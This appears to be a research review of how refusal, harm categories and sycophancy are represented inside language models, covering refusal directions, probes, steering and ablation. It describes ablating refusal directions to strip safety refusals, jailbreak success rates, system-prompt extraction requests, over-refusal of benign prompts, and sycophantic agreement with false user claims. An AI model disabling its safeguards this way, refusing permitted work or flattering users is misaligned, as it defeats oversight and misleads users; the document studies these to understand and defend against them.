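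If this mismatch matters, it should make SORRY-Bench directions more similar to CoCoNot directions than they would otherwise be. The published cosines fit that prediction. The sixteen cosines between SORRY-Bench's four classes and CoCoNot's four impossible or unclear classes all lie between 0.33 and 0.67, while the eight corresponding cosines for the WildGuardMix and XSTest classes lie between −0.06 and 0.31. Other differences between the benchmarks could produce the same pattern. Still, some of the measured similarity between refusing a crime and refusing an unclear question may come from the benign pool, just as unrelated categories can reach a cosine of 0.5 by sharing a contrast set.

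### How large is the shared core?

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar steering effects to a core of sparse autoencoder latents that all refusals share, plus a tail of latents specific to a few classes. For each class, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents by how much more often each activated on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. At the layer where they computed Gemma's directions, any two lists share between 767 and 977 latents.

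They report that 893 latents appear in all eleven lists at that layer. This cannot be right, because any two lists would then share at least 893 latents, and the smallest pairwise overlap is 767. The same inconsistency occurs at the two other layers they examined. The shared core may still be large, but its size is unknown.

The shared benign pool could explain some of the overlap, because a latent that rarely activates on WildGuardMix's benign prompts tends to rank higher for all ten classes that use them. But the pool isn't the whole cause, because the XSTest class has its own benign prompts and its list overlaps with the others just as much. XSTest and hate speech share 977 latents, the most of any pair.

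Classes with more similar directions do not necessarily share more latents. Incomplete requests and the XSTest class share 849 latents although their directions are almost perpendicular, while CoCoNot's safety class and SORRY-Bench's crimes class share only 789 although their directions have a cosine of 0.89.

The lists may overlap because they are so long. Khindkar and Povarova, who used an autoencoder of the same size on the same model, report an average of about 91 active latents per token. A modest set of prompts with identical final tokens may not activate 1,000 latents that favor refusals. The bottom of each list would then be latents tied at or near zero, and these could be the same in every list. Repeating the comparison with only the clearly positive latents would show whether this happened.

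The steering results are better evidence for shared structure. Joad and colleagues built a direction from the top ten latents for each class, and adding it raised refusals in Gemma for every class. Random sets of ten latents had much weaker effects.

The names of the shared latents also depend on the taxonomy. Joad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each latent from the prompts that activated it most strongly, sometimes using all of these prompts and sometimes only those from one class. GPT-4 labeled one latent "Missing-input/external-content requests" when given all the prompts and "Malware and doxxing requests" when given only the crimes class. When given only the unsupported class, its label was about translating or transcribing attachments. They take this as evidence that the latent's meaning varies with context. A simpler explanation is that the latent responds to something broad and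 GPT-4 described whatever class it was shown.

### Checking for topics

The classes differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusing, so Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions only reflect topics. They had a language model describe the subject of every prompt without telling it the class, then merged the descriptions into 18 topics. Politics and law came up in all eleven classes, and technology and health in ten each. The most common topic, violence and weapons, accounted for 12% of the prompts.

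The eleven classes are therefore not just relabeled topics. But a topic found in every class can still affect a direction if it is much more common in some classes than in others, because a difference in means depends on proportions. The check also does not account for how each benchmark phrases its prompts.

Joad and colleagues then tried the reverse by having a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to compute a direction, keeping each prompt's topic but changing the reason to refuse it. They recomputed the direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts, and counted how many replies gave the new reason.

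| Original prompts | Refusal the rewrite invites | Replies giving that reason, unsteered | Steered with the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Inability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Unclear request | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Unsupported format | 6 | 5 |
| Unclear request | Safety | 26 | 33 |
| Inability | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format | Safety | 26 | 30 |

Four of the six rewrites moved the replies toward the new reason, but only the first moved them by much. Increases of four to seven replies out of 50 could partly be chance. But the unsteered model may be the wrong comparison for the last two rows. Before any rewriting, the humanizing and unsupported directions made Gemma say it was unable to help in every reply of the earlier test. If the rewritten prompts come from those classes, getting it to cite safety in 30 or 31 replies out of 50 is a considerable change.

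Joad and colleagues suggest that two of the rewrites failed because a recognizably harmful request leads to a safety refusal regardless of its wording. Removing the obvious signs of harm can change the reason the model gives for not answering. The model gave a safety refusal to a prompt about how to erase evidence from a crime scene, but requested clarification in response to another prompt about how to "get rid of the stuff at the place before they come".

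These results make an explanation based on topic alone unlikely. But they do not separate the reason for refusing from the style of the benchmark, because the model that wrote the new prompts worked from examples of the target class and could have copied their phrasing along with the kind of request.

### Requests for harm and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova's self-reference prompts, which ask Gemma-2-9B-IT to reveal its system prompt or safety rules, belong to none of the eleven classes. Adding the harmful-content direction to these prompts raised the average rate of safety vocabulary from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, far more than a random direction did.

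When a prompt asked for the full text of its safety guidelines, Gemma normally introduced itself as an open-weights assistant. With the direction added, it said that it would not help with "any illegal or harmful activities", treating a question about itself as a harmful request. The direction therefore seems to carry a particular way of refusing, as the yoga example suggested.

Because the test used only ten prompts, a single reply can noticeably change the average. Five of the ten unsteered replies contained no safety vocabulary, but one had a rate of 13.6. Without that reply, the starting average would be about 1.3, so the outlier makes the increase look smaller than it was. However, the word list overstates the increase in talk of danger, because it also counts stock phrases such as "I cannot provide" that come from more formulaic refusals.

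The effect was also lopsided. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to only 2.75 per 100 tokens. On 50 ordinary questions, activating the latents for harmful content caused eight refusals and activating those for self-reference caused seven, while random latents caused none in 150 attempts. Some of the harmful-content refusals were absurd, and one warned that learning Spanish is "potentially dangerous". A smaller Gemma model also used more safety vocabulary after steering, but only over a narrow range of settings before its text became incoherent.

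These figures are rough because each direction comes from ten prompts. But they agree with Joad and colleagues on the main point, which is that a direction from one kind of refusal can change how the model phrases another kind without changing whether it refuses.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Most of these directions mix a judgment that a request is harmful with a decision to refuse it, because the refused prompts are mostly the harmful ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by also including harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

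Zhao and colleagues found that how requests cluster depends on where one reads the activations. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that follow the instruction, requests clustered by whether the model refused. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to their slides.

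Adding either direction to harmless requests produced refusals, so the team needed a test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different words. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", a word of refusal that here meant the request was harmless. This is strong evidence that the two directions do different things.

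According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, different types of risk may have different harmfulness directions, but their refusal directions are more alike. A team using one model and one set of categories could therefore find many directions at the end of the instruction and something closer to one at the end of the prompt. Joad and colleagues read Gemma's activations near the end of the prompt, where the directions for SORRY-Bench's four kinds of harmful or inappropriate request have cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another. This is consistent with a largely shared refusal signal. The much lower cosines come mainly from comparing harmful requests with impossible or unclear ones.

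Joad and colleagues also computed directions with harmfulness held fixed. Their usual direction compares refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones. Its cosine was only about 0.10 with a direction that compares refused and answered benign prompts, and 0.47 with one that compares refused and answered harmful prompts. If the usual direction encoded only the decision to refuse, both numbers should be much higher. However, the benign prompts that a model refuses are unusual and probably differ from the ones it answers in other ways besides being refused.

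Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked more closely at such mistaken refusals by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct legitimate tasks that involved alarming text, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas. The average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied with the task. Within each task, refused prompts lay close to the prompts that the model answered.

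Pooling the tasks made refused and answered prompts look much further apart than they were within any single task. Maskey and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of tasks, which adds differences unrelated to refusing. "Over-refusal" is a reasonable category for measuring how often a model wrongly refuses, but using it to find a direction combines several small differences with a large one between tasks. Maskey and colleagues also found that a classifier could tell mistaken and correct refusals apart perfectly from the earliest layers, but they warn that it may only have picked up differences in wording between the datasets.

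### The form of the request

Another objection is that refusal directions may track a request's phrasing as well as its purpose. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful requests in several grammatical forms while keeping their meaning. All 16 models it tested refused some of the other forms less reliably than they refused commands.

The models' internal representation of harm barely changed with the form of the command. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful commands from a model's activations, and it was about as accurate on the other forms, at roughly 70% throughout. That is modest for a two-way choice, but accuracy would have fallen on the other forms if the models had failed to recognize harm in them. The models' refusals therefore seem to depend on something in addition to harm.

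Klerings and colleagues traced part of the dependence to a latent in Gemma-2-2B that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had answered before, compared with 18% when they strengthened random latents. The model also refused about half to two thirds of the harmless look-alike requests it had answered. Weakening the latent seldom produced a harmful answer, and they found no sign in a separate control that everyday commands trigger refusals. Grammar therefore contributes to refusal but does not determine it. They also found that commands dominate the safety training data of several open models, and that training on more varied phrasing removed most of the weakness to harmful requests in other forms.

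This matters for any study whose classes differ in form. Khindkar and Povarova computed their directions from ten harmful, ten self-reference and ten neutral prompts. Seven of the harmful prompts are commands, as are five of the self-reference prompts and two of the neutral ones. The other neutral prompts are questions such as "What is the speed of light?" Part of their harmful-content direction could therefore represent the difference between a command and a question. This is less of a problem for the contrast that Arditi and colleagues used, because their harmless prompts are also instructions.

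This objection does not mean that refusal directions are illusory. The cake-and-bomb test showed that models represent harm separately, and the latent for commands was much less effective on harmless requests than on harmful ones. But if a class of "harmful requests" consists mostly of commands, the resulting direction will partly encode commands. Adding more classes of harm will not correct this if their requests are all phrased the same way.

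### What holds under coarse and fine classes

*Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, a small project on Llama-2-7b-chat, found as many refusal directions as the classes it started with. It began with three classes (safety, law-breaking and policy) and found three directions. It then dropped law-breaking because it overlapped with the others, added more prompts, and found two directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Next it used five types of harm and found five directions, with cosine similarities from 0.32 to 0.79. It concluded that refusal is "absolutely not a single direction", but its method would have returned one direction per class whatever the model was doing.

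The five directions have an average cosine of 0.50, which a shared pool of benign prompts cannot explain because each class had its own. The types of harm appear to have something in common, whether it is harmfulness, refusal or the way the researchers wrote malicious prompts. The similarities between particular pairs are harder to trust. Fraud was closest to self-harm, at 0.79, and had a cosine of only 0.37 with cybercrime, though most people would group those two together. With 20 harmful and 20 benign prompts per class, this could easily reflect the examples chosen.

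The difference between harmful requests and questions about the model seems more robust. The policy class in the Llama project consisted largely of attempts to extract the system prompt, much like Khindkar and Povarova's self-reference class. Although the two projects used different models and different kinds of benign pool, these classes had similarly low cosines with harmful requests, 0.35 and 0.25.

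Ablation supports the same division. In the Llama project, removing the safety direction made the model comply with harmful requests but not with policy requests. Joad and colleagues found that removing a direction based on harmful requests eliminated most safety refusals in all three of their models, while many refusals of impossible or unclear requests remained. Removing a direction based on mixed classes eliminated refusals more broadly, though how broadly varied a great deal with the prompts they sampled.

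The original finding therefore holds in a narrower form. A direction from pooled harmful requests controls much of a model's refusal of harm, and dividing harm into types does not overturn that, but the direction does not control everything that a benchmark might label a refusal. Most directions can induce refusals under both coarse and fine lists of categories, with exceptions such as the one for incomplete requests in Qwen. The count of eleven and the exact cosines depend on the classes, the benchmarks and the benign prompts. A developer who monitored only the direction for harmful requests could miss a change in how the model handles attempts to extract its system prompt.

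## Harm types: a general signal and what each category adds

A model could distinguish fraud from hate speech even if one direction controls much of its refusal of harmful requests, and it might not divide harms the way researchers' lists do. Studies of harm types have mostly found a large signal that the types share and a smaller one specific to each type. For some types the smaller signal seems to reflect a judgment of harm, while for others it seems to reflect little more than the topic.

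### Where lists of harms come from

Researchers usually borrow harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, from criminal law or from surveys of AI risks. One widely used list of 11 categories comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The paper drew the categories from the uses prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy and Meta's policy for Llama 2, and collected 30 harmful instructions for each. Most of these uses appeared in both policies, but Meta's had no equivalent of economic harm or political campaigning.

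The team left out three uses that OpenAI prohibited: tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and treatment, and high-risk government decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 complied with most such requests. Tailored financial advice stayed on the list. Leaving out the three uses was reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the list partly reflects what two OpenAI models refused in 2023.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, turned the list into a dataset called CatQA. They divided each category into five subcategories and wrote ten questions for each subcategory, 550 in all, with help from a language model that had no safety training.

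CatQA's categories differ in kind. Child abuse is a grave harm to people, malware is a kind of software, and what counts as illegal activity depends on the law. Political campaigning and tailored financial advice are mostly uses that a company doesn't want for its product. As a result, "retirement planning" is one of the 55 subcategories of harm. Many people ask their accountants one of its sample questions, which is how to use tax loopholes to pay less tax on retirement income.

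The categories also overlap. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm. A question about identity theft is under economic harm, although identity theft is a subcategory of fraud. Two almost identical questions about fake news stories linking a group to terrorism are labeled differently, one as "religious intolerance" and the other as "terrorism and extremism". A question about sexual conversations with minors is under adult content, and the sample question for "adult-themed humor" is about drugging someone for sex. A direction for "adult content" computed from such questions would partly be a direction for sexual violence.

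### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories. Each probe distinguished the ten questions in its subcategory from ten ordinary Alpaca prompts, using the outputs of attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data.

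They then measured how many perpendicular directions it takes to describe all 55 probes. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the squared length that the $k$-th component accounts for, the effective rank at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$K(\tau) = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2} \ge \tau \right\}$$

At a threshold of 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. One component, called the dominant direction, accounted for nearly everything. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, but only at lower thresholds.

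To check whether the probes had captured everything, Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes still averaged about 87%. Their effective rank was above 1 in every layer at a threshold of 0.95 but fell to 1 in every layer by 0.84. Harmful questions are therefore easy to recognize along at least two perpendicular directions. The low rank of the first set shows that the 55 probes have similar directions, but it doesn't show that the model has only one direction for harm.

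Sharing a pool of harmless examples can give probes for unrelated categories a cosine of around 0.5, but one component can reach a 95% share only if the cosines are around 0.95, assuming probes of equal length. The additional similarity could come from harmfulness or from the form of the questions. All 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues printed begin with "How can I", while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could do well just by detecting that phrase. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on harmful requests from another benchmark and on school math problems, the average accuracy fell to 65%.

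The words that activated the probes most strongly also raise doubts, because most of the words the probes shared have no obvious connection to harm. The "weapon" and "data theft" probes, read at different layers, had nine of their top ten words in common, including "Halifax" and "spokesman". The remaining word fit the label in each case: "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft.

Shah and colleagues also grouped the 55 probe directions by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 parent categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match by chance, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. This result counts against the parent categories but isn't decisive, because the directions are nearly parallel and each comes from ten questions, so noise may account for most of the differences between them.

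Steering away from the dominant direction raised the share of safe replies on a benchmark of harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%. Ablating the direction raised it only to 91%, as did ablating all 55 directions. Steering cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50% in Llama but had no effect in Qwen, where the jailbreak always worked. Steering can therefore push Llama toward safe replies, but there is little evidence that the model normally depends on this direction. Llama Guard 3, which judged the benchmark replies, used a different list of 11 categories that was based more on types of crime and omitted political campaigning, so it could count a reply as safe even if the reply broke one of CatQA's rules.

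### What is left after removing general harm

Summarizing all the categories with one dominant direction discards what is particular to each. Park and colleagues studied these category-specific parts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of CatQA's 11 categories, they built 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, 20 per subcategory. They built another 100 pairs from a roughly even mix of all the categories. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

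They then computed two kinds of vector from activations at the last token of the user's instruction. The category vector $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the average for a category's harmful prompts minus the average for their harmless partners. The general vector $\mathbf{v}_g$ is the same difference for the mixed pairs. Subtracting the part of $\mathbf{v}_c$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}_g$ leaves the category residual:

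$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_c = \mathbf{v}_c - (\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}_g)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_g$$

The residual is perpendicular to the general harm vector at that layer. For example, if a category vector had a cosine of 0.8 with the general vector, the residual would retain 36% of the category vector's squared length.

Park and colleagues tested each residual by adding it to about 100 harmless instructions. In the first test, they asked the model Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm, and counted how many more times it answered "Certainly" instead of "No". In the second, they gave the model the instruction directly and counted how often it refused. They gave every residual the same length within a model, so the tests compare the residuals' effects regardless of how much of each category vector was left.

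The residuals for hate, harassment and violence (a single category in CatQA) and for adult content raised harm judgments the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice, had little or no effect. Since all the residuals had the same length, these five serve as a control, showing that a residual of that length isn't enough to make a model judge everything harmful.

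Largely the same residuals suggested harm across models, but the residuals that caused refusals varied more. The table gives the rank correlation between models across the 11 categories, where 1 means the categories rank in the same order in both models.

| Models compared | Harm judgments | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

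The two tests can also give different results within a model. In Qwen, the hate residual raised harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the instructions. The illegal-activity residual raised harm judgments by 5.1 points and made it refuse 7.1%. The two refusal rates differ by only about six replies, so their order is uncertain. But the gap between the hate residual's effects on harm judgments and on refusals is far too large to be chance, and it fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

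The agreement on harm judgments could come partly from the prompts, because all three studies of a model used the same list and the same way of building pairs. It therefore may not show that different models arrive at the same categories. In the sample pair for hate, one request is for a post that mocks an ethnic group as subhuman and the other is for a post that celebrates a group's contributions, so the two differ in hostility as well as in harm. The adult-content pair replaces a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, which removes the sexual content. The malware pair replaces a virus that deletes files with a tool that backs them up, and the tone hardly changes. The hate and adult-content residuals may have stood out because hostile or explicit language sounds harmful whatever the request.

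Automatic rewriting has the same problem. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to make CatQA's questions harmless with as few changes as possible. GPT-4 turned the question about drugging someone for sex into one about handling chloroform safely in a laboratory, which changed the subject from sex to chemistry as well as removing the harm.

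The residuals' effect on general harm in later layers also makes the harm-judgment test harder to interpret. Park and colleagues added each residual at a single layer and measured how closely the activations at later layers lined up with the general vector there. Most residuals increased this alignment more than five random directions that were also at right angles to general harm, and stronger pushes had a larger effect. In the harm-judgment test, Park and colleagues added the residuals at every layer. The hate residual might therefore work through a separate representation of hate, or later layers might convert it into the general signal. Repeating the test while removing the general vector from later layers would help distinguish these explanations.

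Park and colleagues list their use of a single taxonomy as a limitation. The general vector is an average over the categories, so changing the list changes every residual. A list with three kinds of hate speech and one of fraud would pull the general vector toward hate speech and probably leave a smaller residual for hate speech. CatQA also puts hate, harassment and violence in one category, with subcategories from cyberbullying to terrorism, so we can't tell from the results which of these produced the large effect. Keeping only refused requests also changes what a label means. If a model readily helps with retirement planning, only the more dubious requests would remain in the category "tailored financial advice".

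### Training on one kind of harm and testing on another

If harm types share a mechanism, a safeguard built for one should also work on others. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *When Do Model Internals Help?* with cybercrime, physical harm, toxicity and a general mixture. One safeguard, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. The others steer the model's activations. Contrastive activation addition uses a difference in means, another method uses a probe's direction, and flow-based steering uses a small network trained to move activations from unsafe toward safe.

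The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helped with cybercrime requests under a jailbreak that discourages refusals. Without a safeguard, it helped with 61%.

| Training examples | DPO | Flow-based steering | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mixture | 25% | 48% | 58% |
| Cybercrime | 42% | 47% | 58% |
| Physical harm | 25% | 48% | 57% |
| Toxicity | 36% | 60% | 58% |

With DPO, training on physical harm or toxicity protected against cybercrime better than training on cybercrime did. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, cybercrime training didn't help at all, while training on either of the other two types reduced the rate from 37% to 28%. One likely reason is that Guan and colleagues had only 787 pairs of replies for cybercrime and used 1,500 for each of the others. Cybercrime was also defined differently in training and testing. The training examples came from one dataset and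 had to carry both its "cybercrime" and "privacy violation" labels, while the test requests came from another benchmark's category for cybercrime and intrusion.

The results depend on the method as much as on the category. Flow-based steering trained on toxicity changed the cybercrime rate by no more than about two points in all three models, while DPO trained on the same pairs cut it by 9 to 25 points. A team that tried only flow-based steering could conclude that toxicity and cybercrime have little in common, the opposite of what a team could conclude from DPO alone. But DPO may teach a model to refuse more readily, which would help with every kind of harm regardless of how the model represents them. The difference in means barely worked even on its own category, so it provides little evidence about what the categories share.

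Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide better evidence that harm types share something, because they removed requests that fit more than one type. They estimated how much each of a model's weights contributed to harmful replies, then set the most important ones to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, sparing any that ordinary tasks also relied on. To test whether weights for malware also mattered for privacy violations, they first excluded requests that involved both, such as malware that steals personal data.

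Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights identified from one type of harm substantially reduced harmful replies of almost every other type, even after they had disabled refusal and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably, while weights for a harmful category hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions. These results concern how a model produces harmful text. The team found that largely different weights support recognizing harm, so models could still represent harm types separately when they read a request.

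As a side effect, the altered models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, the odd category in CatQA. Orgad and colleagues suggest that changing the mechanism for harmful replies also disturbs topics close to those the model has learned to refuse. If so, safety training may have linked a business rule to real harms, which would make financial advice look like a kind of harm inside the model for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

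### Harm directions over the course of training

Following a model through training helps separate what it learns from what is already in the prompts. Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints (saved copies) of the open model OLMo 3 7B, from its random initial weights to the finished chat model. They used seven categories from the BeaverTails dataset, with 1,000 prompts each, and computed a direction for each category by subtracting the average for Alpaca prompts.

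The seven directions never merged into one. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed close together, privacy violation stayed farthest from the rest, and discrimination and hate speech were in between. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction when the model began learning to follow instructions, but the differences remained. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model represents a shared component along with lasting structure for each category.

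Part of this pattern was present before training. In a network with random weights, activations can differ only because the prompts differ, for example when some words appear more often in one category. At this stage, the directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, early scores dropped to about 0.6 to 0.8. They recovered by the end of training, so the trained model detects something beyond the original words.

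The relationships between the directions changed most between the random weights and an early stage of training, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the final arrangement. But the list of categories also affects it, because four of the seven are broadly about crime and the general direction gives all seven equal weight. This alone would tend to place the general direction near the crime categories and make privacy look like an outlier. If four categories had been about personal data and one about violence, violence might have been the outlier.

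Even in fully trained models, probes can still mistake harmful-sounding wording for harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe for a single type of harm could easily make the same mistake, because each type has its own typical vocabulary.

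Steering gives some evidence that the later directions influence the model's behavior. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the finished model incoherent or failed to control refusals reliably, even though they separated the prompts well. Directions from later in pretraining had modest effects, and those from after pretraining had strong ones. Steering toward harm made the model refuse far more, but steering away from it reduced refusals only a little.

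### Which harm categories look distinct

The evidence that these models represent distinct kinds of harm is strongest for hate speech and adult content. Their residuals made harmless instructions seem harmful in three models, and hate speech also stayed partly separate from general harm throughout OLMo's training. Flow-based steering failed to carry over from toxicity to cybercrime, which also supports this distinction. The main doubt is whether the models represent these as types of harm or just respond to hostile and explicit language. A good test would compare texts matched for tone, such as a hateful post and an equally angry post about a parking fine.

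Privacy is more ambiguous. It was the clearest outlier in OLMo, but in Park and colleagues' test its residual raised harm judgments only a little. A category can have an unusual direction because its prompts are about an unusual subject, so its distance from the other categories doesn't show that a model treats it as a separate harm. Child abuse, physical harm and illegal activity also had small effects, and there is too little evidence to classify them with confidence.

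Malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and tailored financial advice look most like topic labels. Once the general signal is removed, what remains of them seems to identify the subject of a request without making the request seem any more dangerous. Models may still recognize fraud or malware as harmful.

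## Sycophancy: what happens when one label is split

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily, but they differ on which behaviors count. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Open agreement with a checkable false claim appeared in 44 of the papers, and subtle deference to the user's abilities appeared in only one.

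They also asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviors were. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about what it includes. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. The choice of definition can also change how models rank. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give way when a user disputes a fact. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice.

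*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses people's ratings to split the label in yet another way, into three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to like excitement but not obsequiousness.

Researchers who look for sycophancy inside a model have split it in two main ways. Some use outcome-defined categories, based on facts about the conversation, such as whether the user was right and whether the model agreed. Others use motive-defined categories, based on a supposed reason for agreeing, such as a wish to avoid conflict. Ye and colleagues leave motives out of their taxonomy because intent is "not directly observable" in most studies.

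### Agreeing with true and false claims

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) splits agreement by whether the user's claim is true. In one example, the user says what they believe 18 − 12 is and asks for the model's view.

| User's claim | Model answers 5 | Model answers 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 5 | Sycophantic agreement | Correct disagreement |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | Incorrect disagreement | Genuine agreement |

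The researchers varied praise separately from agreement. The reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5" counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. They presented the user as a mathematics professor so that the praise would be clearly undeserved.

Agreeing with a false claim is only sycophantic if the model knows better. The team therefore asked each question without any user claim and kept it only if the model reliably gave the correct answer, $y^*$. That answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best answer, $y^{(2)}$, and to appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies:

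$$\log p(y^*) - \log p(y^{(2)}) \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{share of samples giving } y^* \ge 0.8$$

They built nine datasets this way. One contains simple arithmetic, and the other eight factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. For each dataset and behavior, they computed a difference in means from activations at the end of the reply, then found the main direction the datasets shared.

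In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. It rose moderately after layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

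Steering along each direction mostly changed the behavior it came from. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
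| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The effects were smaller on harder questions. On a benchmark of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim 49.8% of the time. Steering toward sycophantic agreement raised that figure only to 52.7%, and steering away from it lowered the figure only to 45.3%, though genuine agreement stayed almost unchanged.

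The separation of praise from agreement seems solid, and it matters in practice because training a model to resist false claims may not make it less flattering. Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why other teams could steer "sycophancy" with a single direction, such as a persona vector. As with pooled refusals, a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behavior in the mixture.

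### Is it sycophancy or falsehood?

The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement is harder to interpret because the two also differ in truth, with the model's answer here always false when the agreement is sycophantic and always true when it is genuine. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim in the controlled datasets, so the researchers seem to have supplied the text of most of the sycophantic replies.

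A model could produce all these results without representing sycophancy at all. Suppose it represents only whether a reply agrees with the user, along a vector $\mathbf{a}$, and whether the answer is true, along a perpendicular vector $\mathbf{t}$. Sycophantic agreement is then $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{t}$, and genuine agreement is $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{t}$. Correct disagreement is $-\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{t}$, and incorrect disagreement is $-\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{t}$. If the four are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with all the other replies gives

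$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{t}), \qquad \mathbf{r}_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{t}), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{r}_{\text{syc}}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2}$$

In early layers that represent agreement but not yet truth, the cosine is close to 1. It falls to 0 when the model represents agreement and truth equally strongly. The observed 0.07 would mean that $\mathbf{t}$ has about 87% of the squared length of $\mathbf{a}$.

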